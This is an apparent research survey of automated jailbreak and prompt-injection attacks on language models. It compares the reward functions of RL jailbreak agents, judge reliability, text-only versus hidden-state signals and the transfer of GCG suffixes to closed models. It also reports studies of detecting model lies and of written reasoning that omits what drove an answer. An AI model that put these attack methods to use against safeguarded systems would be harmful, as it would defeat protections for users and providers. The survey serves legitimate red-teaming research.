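RLbreaker, RL-JACK and TrailBlazer reward the agent when the target's reply resembles a reference answer. The attacker first collects an answer to each harmful question from a model without safety training. An encoder turns the target's reply and the reference answer into vectors u and v, and the reward is their cosine similarity:

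r = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Because it varies continuously, it can reward partial progress before the first success. When Chen and colleagues replaced it in RL-JACK with a check for refusal phrases, the success rate on Llama-2-70B fell from 62.5% to 40%.

Similarity separates refusals from answers less clearly than you would expect from the formula. In RL-JACK's tests, a score of 0.6 still meant the target had refused, while a score above 0.75 counted as a success in training. Refusals probably score this high because they often mention the same subject as the reference answer.

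RLbreaker treats any score above 0.7 as a success during training. But PAIR, the attack that rewrites prompts after reading refusals, averaged 0.70 on Llama-2-70B, and GPT-4 judged only 1% of its attacks successful. RLbreaker averaged 0.80 on the same model with a 53% success rate. On Mixtral-8x7B, another open model, RLbreaker averaged only 0.75 but succeeded every time.

Lin and colleagues object that this kind of reward pushes the target towards another model's answers, and may fail if the target would answer differently. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful answer can score low because it differs from the reference. They also found that the method could cope with missing references, since RLbreaker's success rate on Llama-2-7B fell only from 74% to 71% when they replaced 20% of the reference answers with refusals.

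PathSeeker needs no reference answers. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, scores how likely each reply is to be harmful on a scale from 0 to 200. PathSeeker also measures what its designers call vocabulary richness. GPT-4o mini picks out the parts of the reply that could answer the question, and a program counts the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in them. The count appears to include repeated words, so it measures the amount of relevant text more than the variety of its vocabulary.

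The reward is the average of two parts, which depend on how much each of these two scores changes from one reply to the next. If a score rises by Δ, its part is log(1 + Δ), and if it falls by Δ, its part is −log(1 + Δ). For example, if the word count rises from 4 to 24 and the judge's score rises from 20 to 50, the two parts are log 21 = 3.04 and log 31 = 3.43, so the reward is 3.24.

This formula can reward an agent that makes no overall progress. If the word count rises by 20 in two steps of 10, the agent earns 2 × log 11 = 4.80 for that part. If it then falls by 20 in one step, the agent loses only 3.04. PathSeeker also draws a new question every round, so a reply may be longer because the new question is less sensitive rather than because the agent chose a better rewriting.

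Lin and colleagues tested each reward separately on Llama-2-7B. They ran PathSeeker for 3,000 rounds and then tried its best template on 100 harmful questions.

| Choice of rewriting | Success with the best template | Success with any of the five best |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74% | 91% |
| Learned from richness alone | 70% | 92% |
| Learned from the judge alone | 74% | 95% |
| Learned from both | 98% | 98% |

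Neither reward alone did better than random choice when success depended on the best template, but both together added 24 percentage points. The rewards may complement each other, because a high judge score can show that a long reply is harmful as well as detailed. Luck may also have contributed, because the researchers report only one figure for each setting, and a search that happens to produce one very good template gets a high score. When any of the five best templates could count, the gap between random choice and the full system was only seven points.

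A graded reward also worked better than a yes-or-no signal in AGR's tests on Qwen3-8B. The attack succeeded 88% of the time with the full GPT-4 judge score as the reward, and 82% when only complete successes were rewarded. With the attention-based reward, which the attacker can't compute from text, it succeeded 96% of the time.

### How much the result depends on the judge

PathSeeker's best template succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82% of the time when GPT-4o mini classified the replies, but 45% of the time when Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, did. GPT-4o mini had also supplied half of the reward during training, so if the agents learned to produce replies that it wrongly classified as harmful, those replies would count as successes in the final test.

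The choice of judge also changed the ranking of attacks. On Llama-2-13B, PathSeeker beat an attack called Cipher 94% to 89% with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but lost 62% to 81% with Llama Guard.

Lin and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4o mini's verdicts by hand, drawn from all their experiments, and found no mistakes. This suggests that the judge was usually right, but few of the 50 are likely to have concerned Claude, so the check doesn't resolve the disagreement over that model. If the two judges scored the same 100 replies from Claude, they disagreed on at least 37.

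Simpler measures of success can disagree even more. GPTFuzzer, an attack that rewrites templates at random, succeeded on 1% of questions against Llama-2-70B when Chen and colleagues counted replies without refusal phrases. Its success rate was 79% according to a classifier for harmful content and 15% according to GPT-4. The phrase check misses replies that begin with a refusal and then answer the question, while the classifier sometimes flags replies that sound harmful but don't answer the question.

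Yoon and colleagues used three judges to compare RLbreaker with TrailBlazer:

| Judge | Llama 3.2-11B, RLbreaker | Llama 3.2-11B, TrailBlazer | GPT-oss-20B, RLbreaker | GPT-oss-20B, TrailBlazer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 96% | 4% | 85% |
| GPT-oss | 22% | 80% | 3% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 62% | 1% | 22% |

TrailBlazer did better under all three judges, but its advantage on GPT-oss-20B was 81 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 21 with Gemini. Yoon and colleagues explain that GPT-4o often counts vague or metaphorical replies as harmful, while the other two usually don't.

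The AGR paper tested two judges on 100 replies labeled by three people. GPT-4 agreed with the majority label on 96, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 94. People would still have to label TrailBlazer's own replies to show whether 85% or 22% is closer to the truth.

### Learned choices compared with random ones

If the state contains useful information, an agent that uses it should choose better rewritings than a program that picks at random. Four of the systems have published figures for this comparison:

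| System | Target | Random choice | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-JACK | Vicuna-7B | 2% | 90% |
| RL-JACK | Llama-2-70B | 0% | 62.5% |
| PathSeeker | Llama-2-7B | 74% | 98% |
| PathSeeker | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 100% |
| xJailbreak | GPT-4o mini | 63% | 78% |
| xJailbreak | Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 63% |
| AGR | Qwen3-8B | 64% | 96% |

The benefit of learning varies widely, even between similar systems. Lee and colleagues adapted xJailbreak's ten kinds of rewriting from RL-JACK. Choosing among these ten at random succeeded 62 to 77% of the time across four targets, compared with 0 to 2% for random choice in RL-JACK's own tests. The two experiments used different targets, helper models and definitions of success, and xJailbreak allowed up to ten steps instead of five. In xJailbreak, the trained agent was within three points of random choice on three of the four targets, so some or all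 of these differences evidently affected the success rate more than learning did there.

PathSeeker's results also show that the training method matters. A single agent that chose how to rewrite both the question and the template reached 78% on Llama-2-7B, only four points above random choice. Two agents trained together, one for each task, reached 98%. Both versions apparently received the same information, so a difference in the state can't explain the 20-point gap.

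More information doesn't necessarily help an agent that can't use it well. Chen and colleagues replaced RLbreaker's trained agent with Vicuna-13B, a language model not trained for the task. Although Vicuna read the last prompt, the target's reply and the earlier exchanges before choosing how to rewrite the prompt, it did notably worse than the trained agent, which received only the prompt. Vicuna-13B is weak by current standards, so a stronger model might have made better use of the replies.

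Comparing a learning attacker with one that chooses at random tests the whole learning system. To measure what the state representation contributes, researchers have to change that representation and keep everything else the same.

### Adding history to the state

TrailBlazer comes closest to such a test. Yoon and colleagues trained agents on 364 harmful requests and tested them on 156 others, allowing up to 50 queries per request. GPT-4o judged the replies.

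| State | Llama 3.2-11B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt (RLbreaker) | 37% | 4% |
| Current prompt and five past steps | 60% | 75% |
| Current prompt and five past steps, weighted | 96% | 85% |

In the weighted version, the system weights each past step by comparing it with the current prompt. The weights add up to 1, and the agent receives a weighted sum of the past steps instead of each one separately. This reduces the state from about 6,200 numbers to about 2,050, so the improvement may come partly from the smaller state being easier to learn from, and not only from emphasising the most relevant steps.

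With only one past step, the weighted version succeeded on 65% of requests to Llama. Weighting could not have contributed to this result, because the weight on a single step is always 1. Five unweighted steps succeeded on 60%, a difference of eight requests that could be chance. The last step alone may therefore provide most of the benefit of unweighted history.

With weighting, success rose to 85% for two steps, 83% for three, 90% for four and 96% for five. Yoon and colleagues used four steps for the other targets but five for Llama, "to boost the performance". They found five steps to be best on the same requests they used to report results, so the 96% may be slightly too high.

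It isn't clear how much the replies contributed, because TrailBlazer adds past prompts, actions, rewards and reply features together. A list of past actions could help an agent avoid repeating a failed rewriting, even without information about the target's replies. Of the roughly 1,030 numbers that describe each past step, only five (the four crude features and the reward) come from the reply. A clearer test would add these values one at a time, or replace them with values from unrelated attempts. If success stayed the same with unrelated values, the replies would not be contributing.

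Including past rewards also makes the attack more demanding. RLbreaker needs reference answers only during training. TrailBlazer's policy uses past rewards to choose its next action, so the attacker presumably also needs a reference answer for each new request.

Besides the state, the two systems may differ in whether they use a critic, the part of the usual training algorithm that predicts future reward from the state. RLbreaker's designers removed the critic because inaccurate predictions made learning worse, but TrailBlazer's description includes one. If only TrailBlazer used a critic in this comparison, the critic may account for some of the improvement.

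RLbreaker's 37% success rate on Llama also seems low for an agent with a prompt-only state. An RLbreaker agent trained on Qwen3-14B reached 53% on Llama without further training. When Yoon and colleagues instructed Llama to rephrase each prompt before answering, a common defence against jailbreaks, RLbreaker's success rate rose to 91% and TrailBlazer's to 98%. A prompt-only agent can therefore do very well on Llama in some conditions, and the 59-point gap in the main test partly reflects a weak baseline.

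The same may be true of GPT-oss-20B. RLbreaker succeeded on only 4% of requests, but FlipAttack, which uses a fixed template and needs no training, succeeded on 52% with repeated tries. Yoon and colleagues suggest that agents without history get stuck in a series of refusals and can't tell that they need to change their approach. That is plausible, but to notice this an agent would need only a record that earlier attempts had failed, not an estimate of the model's hidden states.

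### Using a trained agent on another model

An agent that had learned to infer a model's internal state from its replies should be able to do so with more than one model. After training on Llama, TrailBlazer's agent succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama but only 1% of requests to GPT-oss-20B. RLbreaker's Llama-trained agent also reached 1%, so TrailBlazer's use of history made no difference on GPT-oss-20B. This suggests that TrailBlazer's agent had mostly learned which rewritings worked on Llama.

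Agents did much better when moved from a harder target to an easier one. After training on GPT-oss-20B, TrailBlazer's agent succeeded on 94% of requests to Llama. In RL-JACK, an agent trained on Vicuna-7B succeeded 9% of the time on Llama-2-70B, while one trained on Llama-2-70B succeeded 93% of the time on Vicuna-7B. Rewritings that work on a well-defended model may also work on weaker ones, whatever the agent's state representation contains.

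PathSeeker's agents also transferred to some extent. On Llama-3.1-405B, agents trained on another model reached 55%, compared with 44% for agents that started from scratch. But the best template borrowed from an attack on a different model reached 64%. Using a fixed template requires no state, so much of what PathSeeker learns seems to be in the templates it produces.

### Newer designs and newer targets

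Some recent attackers work directly from the reply text instead of a specially designed state vector. Nasr and colleagues gave the defended system's reply and a score to a language model, which used both to write the next attempt. An attacker like this can use details of a partial answer that TrailBlazer's four features leave out, and it can process a long reply without first compressing it into an embedding.

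*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) treats the target's reply as an observation from which the agent constructs an approximate state. Distinguishing the observation from the state is useful when a separate safety filter is active. In the paper's experiments, the filter replaces a blocked prompt or reply with the same fixed refusal, so the observation may contain nothing that the target wrote.

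The 2024 results come from models that are now old, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on the strongest models of late 2026. TrailBlazer used newer targets, but all were open models with 11 to 20 billion weights. Yoon and colleagues also tried to train agents on GPT-5.2 and Gemini through their commercial interfaces, but account restrictions stopped them before they finished.

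## Text signals compared with real logits and hidden states

To measure how well text substitutes for a model's internals, researchers can take an open model, compute a signal from its replies alone, and compare it with the logits or hidden states for the same inputs. Only a few studies make this comparison directly. More often, researchers compare how well the two signals predict something else, usually whether the model's answer is correct. This is weaker evidence about the internal state, because two signals can predict correctness equally well and still disagree about individual answers.

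Most of these studies use AUC to measure how well a signal separates wrong answers from correct ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Choosing between two inputs

Zhang and colleagues found Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ratings of its own confidence too coarse to guide an attack. They got a more useful signal by showing the model two versions of a picture and asking it to choose between them.

They checked these choices against the model's true logits. At each step of an attack, they recorded whether the model chose the newly altered picture over the previous one, and how much the correct label's logit differed between the two. On average, the choices followed the logit difference. The model sometimes chose a new picture that was worse for the attacker, but only when the difference was small. More often, it rejected a new picture that was better for the attacker.

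Neither mistake does much harm to the attack, which is a simple hill climb. The attacker makes a random change to the picture, asks the model to compare the two versions, and keeps the change if the model picks the new one. The attacker only needs to know which version is better, not by how much. Wrongly accepting a slightly worse picture sets the search back only a little. Wrongly rejecting a better one only means more queries, so if the model rejects half of the useful changes, the search takes about twice as long.

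Zhang and colleagues describe this as using the model's introspection, but the choices may depend only on what is visible in the pictures. In one of their logs, the model justified its choice by saying that a coloured shape covered the fish, which another capable model could also have noticed. A good test would be to have a second model make the same comparisons. If its choices followed Qwen's logits as closely as Qwen's own do, the comparisons would still be useful to an attacker, but they wouldn't reveal anything specific to the target.

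### Attacks guided by comparisons

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 57 photographs, with up to 1,000 queries for each. An attack succeeded if the target model stopped recognising the object. They also tested a transfer attack, which alters a photograph to fool three open image models and then sends it to the target model. The last column shows the same kind of search guided by log-probabilities instead of text.

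| Target | Text feedback | Transfer | Transfer, then text feedback | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5% | 67% | 67% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21% | 68% | 72% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47% | 76% | 77% | 83% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26% | 58% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28% | 63% | 70% | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 93% | 95% | 88% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35% | 72% | 81% | Unavailable |
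| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 46% | 35% | 60% | Unavailable |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14% | 49% | 56% | Unavailable |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 32% | 65% | Unavailable |

Every model recognised all 57 objects before the attack, so text feedback helped. But transfer alone did better than text feedback on every model except Claude Haiku 3.5. Log-probabilities also beat text by a wide margin on the Qwen models and GPT-4o mini. On Llama-3.2-90B, however, text succeeded more than twice as often as log-probabilities. Extra information shouldn't make an attack worse, so the log-probability attack was probably a poor fit for that model.

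A harder version of the task was to make the model see one particular wrong object. Attacks using text feedback never achieved this on the Qwen and Llama models, although attacks using log-probabilities did.

Text feedback compared much better in attacks on prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests. They also tested 56 cases of prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are hidden in material that the model processes for a user.

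| Attack | Target | Before the search | Text feedback | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Llama-3.1-70B | 42% | 75% | 61% |
| Prompt injection | GPT-4o mini | 32% | 88% | 86% |
| Prompt injection | GPT-4o | 23% | 75% | 77% |
| Prompt injection | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 29% | 55% | Unavailable |
| Prompt injection | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 27% | 63% | Unavailable |
| Jailbreak | Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% |
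| Jailbreak | Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak | GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 98% | 56% |
| Jailbreak | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 100% | Unavailable |
| Jailbreak | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 40% | Unavailable |

The jailbreaks took between 5 and 79 queries on average, depending on the model. These results don't show how much the comparisons contributed, because the table doesn't include a search that makes the same number of random changes without using the model's choices. The starting prompt already worked on 54% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, and the full attack needed only six queries on average, so repeated attempts alone might have produced many of the successes. In Collu and colleagues' tests of AutoDAN, random word substitution accounted for most of the effect on two of the three models.

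The starting prompts also mattered. Zhang and colleagues began with strong templates that other researchers had written for particular models. When they started from random text instead, the success rate fell from 100% to 78% on Claude Sonnet 3.5 but stayed at 100% on Llama-3.1-70B.

On GPT-4.1 mini, the text-based search beat the one based on log-probabilities, but the two had different aims. The log-probability search was designed to make an agreeable opening more likely, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this triggered the model's defences. A better use of the same log-probabilities might have matched or beaten the text-based search.

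The comparison signal can also disappear altogether. GPT-4o mini refused to compare jailbreak prompts, which left the search with nothing to follow.

### Whether more capable models give better signals

Zhang and colleagues argue that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they make better comparisons. Their Qwen results support this: text-only attacks on pictures succeeded 5% of the time on the smallest model, 21% on the next and 47% on the largest. The smallest model always chose the first picture, even when the researchers swapped the order, so its choices contained no information about the pictures.

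Text feedback achieved about 6% of the log-probability success rate on the smallest Qwen model and 57% on the largest. This probably reflects better comparisons rather than a model that is easier to fool, because with log-probabilities the attack succeeded less often on the largest model (83%) than on the smallest (93%).

Other model families don't show the same pattern. The two Llama models differed by one picture out of 57. The attack succeeded on 46% of pictures with Claude Haiku 3.5, but only 14% with the more capable Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 26% with Claude Opus 4. It also did worse on GPT-5 mini than on GPT-4o mini. Without log-probabilities from the Claude models, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the stronger ones made worse comparisons or were better at recognising altered pictures. I think the results show that a model needs some minimum ability before its comparisons are useful,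 but not that the signal keeps improving beyond that point.

### Stated confidence

The coarse ratings that Zhang and colleagues saw also appear when models answer ordinary questions. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion weights) how confident they were in their answers to factual and mathematical questions. Of 15,000 ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher.

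The ratings also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they used five verbal labels instead of numbers, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.13. In a third version, the models could skip a question to avoid a penalty for a wrong answer, and they skipped 27% of the questions for which they had given a rating of 90 or more. If ratings reflected one stable internal quantity, changing the format should have made much less difference.

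Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question and with a probe on the hidden states. The last two signals agreed moderately with each other in most tests, but stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.09 with them.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were correct. On the same questions, probes of their hidden states predicted correctness with AUCs between 0.6 and 0.8, so the hidden states contained information about correctness that was missing from the stated confidence.

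One possible reason is that the model represents stated confidence and actual accuracy separately. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the two correspond to perpendicular directions in the hidden states, so one can change without the other. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects the confidence ratings by reading the internal accuracy signal and steering the model's output to match it.

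Training can also teach a model to express information from its hidden states in text. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to state the confidence that a probe had read from its hidden states. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on the kinds of question used in training and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other kinds. A developer can therefore make a model's confidence ratings much more informative, but someone attacking a closed model can't, because the method requires access to the hidden states and changes to the weights.

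Calibration error alone can be a misleading measure of a signal. A model that answers 28% of questions correctly and always states 28% confidence has zero calibration error, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone find the correct answers. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, after they adjusted each signal to match observed accuracy, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than answer agreement (0.037 versus 0.070) but was only half as good at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

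Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. A probe had about half the calibration error of the model's stated confidence (0.044 versus 0.093), but the two ranked forecasts equally well, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758. An attacker usually needs a ranking, so poorly calibrated ratings would still be useful if they put prompts in the right order, which they can't do if nearly all of them are the same number.

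### Agreement among repeated answers

Instead of asking for a rating, an outsider can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure of agreement that ignores differences in wording. A second model groups answers with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The semantic entropy is then

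H = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

where p(C) is the probability of group C. In the text-only version, p(C) is simply the share of answers in the group. If eight answers out of ten mean Paris and two mean Lyon, the entropy is 0.50. If all ten mean Paris, it is 0.

A model's hidden states contain information about its semantic entropy. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict from one hidden state whether a model's answers would have high or low semantic entropy. The AUCs ranged from 0.7 to 0.95 across models and sets of questions. The probes worked almost as well using a hidden state from before the model began its answer.

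Kossen and colleagues checked that the probes weren't relying on some accidental feature of the questions by giving Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy also fell, although its training data included no such passages.

Probes pick up some information that is already in the question itself. On one medical dataset, Kossen and colleagues suspected that their probe did well partly by recognising yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers. Ghosh and colleagues tested how much the question reveals with a classifier that saw only its words. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the classifier predicted inconsistent answers at least as well as a probe in the first layer where probes became useful. Text-only attackers can also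 use the wording of a question, so lacking access to hidden states may hurt them less than the probe's AUC suggests.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements, compares text and internals by running 16 detection methods on the same answers from four open models. This table shows the AUCs on question answering for the best method of each kind.

| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement among answers | Token probabilities | Hidden states and other internals |
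|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

On all four models, the best method using internals beat the best answer-agreement method by 7 to 18 points. This comparison favours internal methods because the benchmark includes eight of them and only three agreement methods. Across all tasks on Llama-3.2-3B, the average internal method did no better than the average text method. Some of the strongest internal methods were also trained on answers labelled as true or false, whereas the agreement methods needed no training, so part of the gap may come from the labels.

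The gap also depends on the task. On mathematics with Qwen3-14B, agreement and internals both reached 0.82. On choosing and using software tools with Llama-3.1-8B, internals reached 0.93 and agreement 0.79.

Long answers seem especially hard to check by sampling. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.68 for semantic entropy on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.89 for a linear probe.

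On short factual questions, either text signals or internal signals can perform better. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with a probe trained to predict correctness.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
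| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.54 |

Semantic entropy and the probe's scores were moderately correlated, which shows that they contain partly different information, and combining them usually worked better than using either alone. On many questions, all of Qwen's sampled answers had the same meaning, so the semantic entropy was zero whether they were right or wrong. The probe gave these questions a wide range of risk scores, often higher for wrong answers, so the hidden states contained information about correctness that the sampled text didn't.

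### Follow-up questions

An outsider can also look for indirect signs of a model's state in its answers to other questions. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) tried this on lies, which they defined as wrong answers to questions the model normally gets right. After each statement, they asked 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, each separately from the same point in the conversation. Some questions concerned lying, some were factual and some had no clear answer. They then used a simple classifier to estimate from the answers whether the statement was a lie.

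The classifier was trained on GPT-3.5, which had been instructed to lie or tell the truth. On new topics, its AUC was above 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.76 in role-playing scenarios where the model had a reason to lie but wasn't instructed to. When a user's suggestion led the model to a wrong answer, the AUC was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also replaced each yes or no answer with the difference between the log-probabilities of the two words. This helped most in the difficult cases.

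| Type of lie | Follow-up questions | AUC from yes-or-no answers | AUC from log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a reason to lie | About lying | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | About lying | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Lying about one topic only | With no clear answer | 0.55 | 0.99 |

The yes-or-no version recorded only the more likely word. If a lie raises the probability of "yes" from 60% to 80%, the recorded answer is "yes" either way, but the log-probabilities show the change. Repeated sampling could recover some of this information, though Pacchiardi and colleagues didn't test that.

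Unlike the previous study, *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (2025) compared follow-up questions with hidden states. Sam, Finzi and Kolter asked a model roughly 50 questions about each of its answers and used the probability of "yes" to each question to predict whether the answer was correct. The table gives AUCs for some of their tests on Llama 3 models, including tests where follow-up questions did better than hidden states and tests where they did worse.

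| Task and model size | Follow-up questions | Hidden state | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open factual questions), 70B | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage), 70B | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements), 3B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice), 3B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DHate (classifying hate speech), 70B | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

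Replies to follow-up questions can predict correctness better than the hidden-state method, which read only one vector, at the last token. Each follow-up question makes the model process its answer again, and this extra computation can produce information that a linear classifier can't get from the original vector. A classifier that read the hidden states during the follow-up questions might have done better still.

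These results also aren't strictly text-only, because the method uses the probability of "yes". When Sam and colleagues estimated that probability from sampled replies instead, the AUC fell by less than two points, but they showed this only for GPT-3.5 on HaluEval. Sampling several replies to each of 50 questions would take hundreds of queries per answer.

The large advantage on open factual questions didn't carry over to GPT-4o mini. Follow-up questions had an AUC of 0.68 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.70 for a simple measure of agreement among ten answers. On SQuAD, the figures were 0.71 and 0.72.

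Follow-up questions worked much better for detecting hidden instructions. Sam and colleagues gave some copies of GPT-4o mini a system prompt telling it to answer incorrectly or put bugs in its code. A classifier distinguished these from normal copies with 93% accuracy on question answering and 100% on code. It was only 54% accurate at detecting a mild instruction to be helpful and cautious. The method would also be hard for an outsider to use on a commercial chatbot, because training the classifier requires examples from copies with known system prompts.

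### Visible reasoning

A model's written reasoning contains much more information than a yes-or-no answer, and attackers who could read it needed far fewer queries in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests. But the reasoning may not describe what determined the answer.

Sarfati and colleagues tested this by removing news articles from their forecasting model's prompt. In 23% of the cases where removing articles strongly affected the forecast, the written reasoning didn't change to reflect it. The size of the change in the forecast correlated with the change in the reasoning at 0.22, compared with 0.57 for probes on the hidden states. The probes also predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

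The reasoning was more reliable when the researchers added false evidence than when they removed real evidence. The model failed to disclose the influence of the false evidence in only 2.9% of cases. A reader may therefore learn which parts of the prompt the model used, but not how its answer would change if a part were missing, which an attacker needs to know when deciding what to reword.

Sarfati and colleagues also found that the forecasts were largely settled before the model began to reason. They could usually recover the model's eventual answer and confidence by making it answer immediately. Stopping early on suitable questions cut the generated text by 30 to 47% without reducing accuracy.

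This evidence comes from small forecasting models, and other tasks may depend more on written reasoning. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and Wang and colleagues found in November 2026 that this ability is closely correlated with improvements in pretraining. The reasoning text may therefore become a less complete record of the model's computation, even when a provider shows it.

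### What the comparisons imply for refusals

Text reflects some internal properties well, including which of two inputs a capable model favours and how uncertain it is about a factual answer. It is much worse at reflecting absolute confidence, at least in models without special training, and small changes in probability that don't alter the reply. A refusal often hides these small changes.

If every sampled reply to two prompts is the same refusal, semantic entropy is zero for both, so it can't distinguish them even if the model is much more likely to comply with one.

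Comparisons could get around this problem because the attacker asks the model about the prompts instead of submitting them, counting the replies and waiting for a refusal to change. But Zhang and colleagues checked the model's choices against its logits only for pictures. A model might correctly judge which picture shows less of a fish and still predict poorly which of two harmful prompts it would refuse. The high jailbreak success rates suggest that such predictions can be useful, but they don't show how accurate the predictions are, because there was no control that ignored them.

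## Results against closed models, with and without an open substitute

An attacker who can't read a closed model's hidden states can read those of an open surrogate, assuming that the two models refuse for similar reasons. The attacker uses the surrogate to develop or select prompts on their own computer and sends only the most promising ones to the target. A prompt transfers if it also works on a model the attacker didn't develop it on.

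Attacks developed on an open substitute have transferred well to some closed models and hardly at all to others. Attackers who used only the closed model's input and output text have often succeeded too, so a substitute isn't necessary, but it can reduce the number of queries the provider sees.

### Transfer since 2023

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG, the gradient attack, and used it against models whose gradients they could not compute. They searched for suffixes that made versions of two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, comply with 25 harmful requests. They then sent commercial models 388 test requests with these suffixes added.

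| Target | Request alone | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker gets several tries at each request. For PaLM 2, the researchers also sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied.

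Adding Guanaco to the surrogates raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it slightly on GPT-4. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, which may help explain why suffixes from Vicuna alone worked on OpenAI's models but almost never on Anthropic's.

Zou and colleagues also found that searching for longer sometimes made transfer worse, because the suffix became too closely fitted to the open models. When this happens, an attacker who tests only on the open models sees steady progress while the suffix becomes less effective on the target.

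Later results are mixed. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes transfer as inconsistent and unpredictable, especially when the target has had extensive safety training. For example, TrailBlazer's agent succeeded on only 1% of requests to GPT-oss-20B after training on Llama.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* is more optimistic about transfer between large and small models, and proposes using it as a basis for defence. It gives the example of a prompt developed on Llama-3-70B that also drew an unsafe reply from OPT-125m. But OPT-125m is a small model from 2022 without safety training, so its reply is weak evidence that the two models share a vulnerability.

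### Whether similar models fall for the same prompts

Angell and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent text similarly. They gave 10,000 harmless prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In each model, they found the 100 prompts whose hidden states were closest to those of each prompt. The similarity of two models is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

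where G is the set of neighbouring pairs in one model and G′ the set in the other. If two models agree on 50 of every prompt's 100 neighbours, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The measure depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so it works even when the models' hidden states have different lengths.

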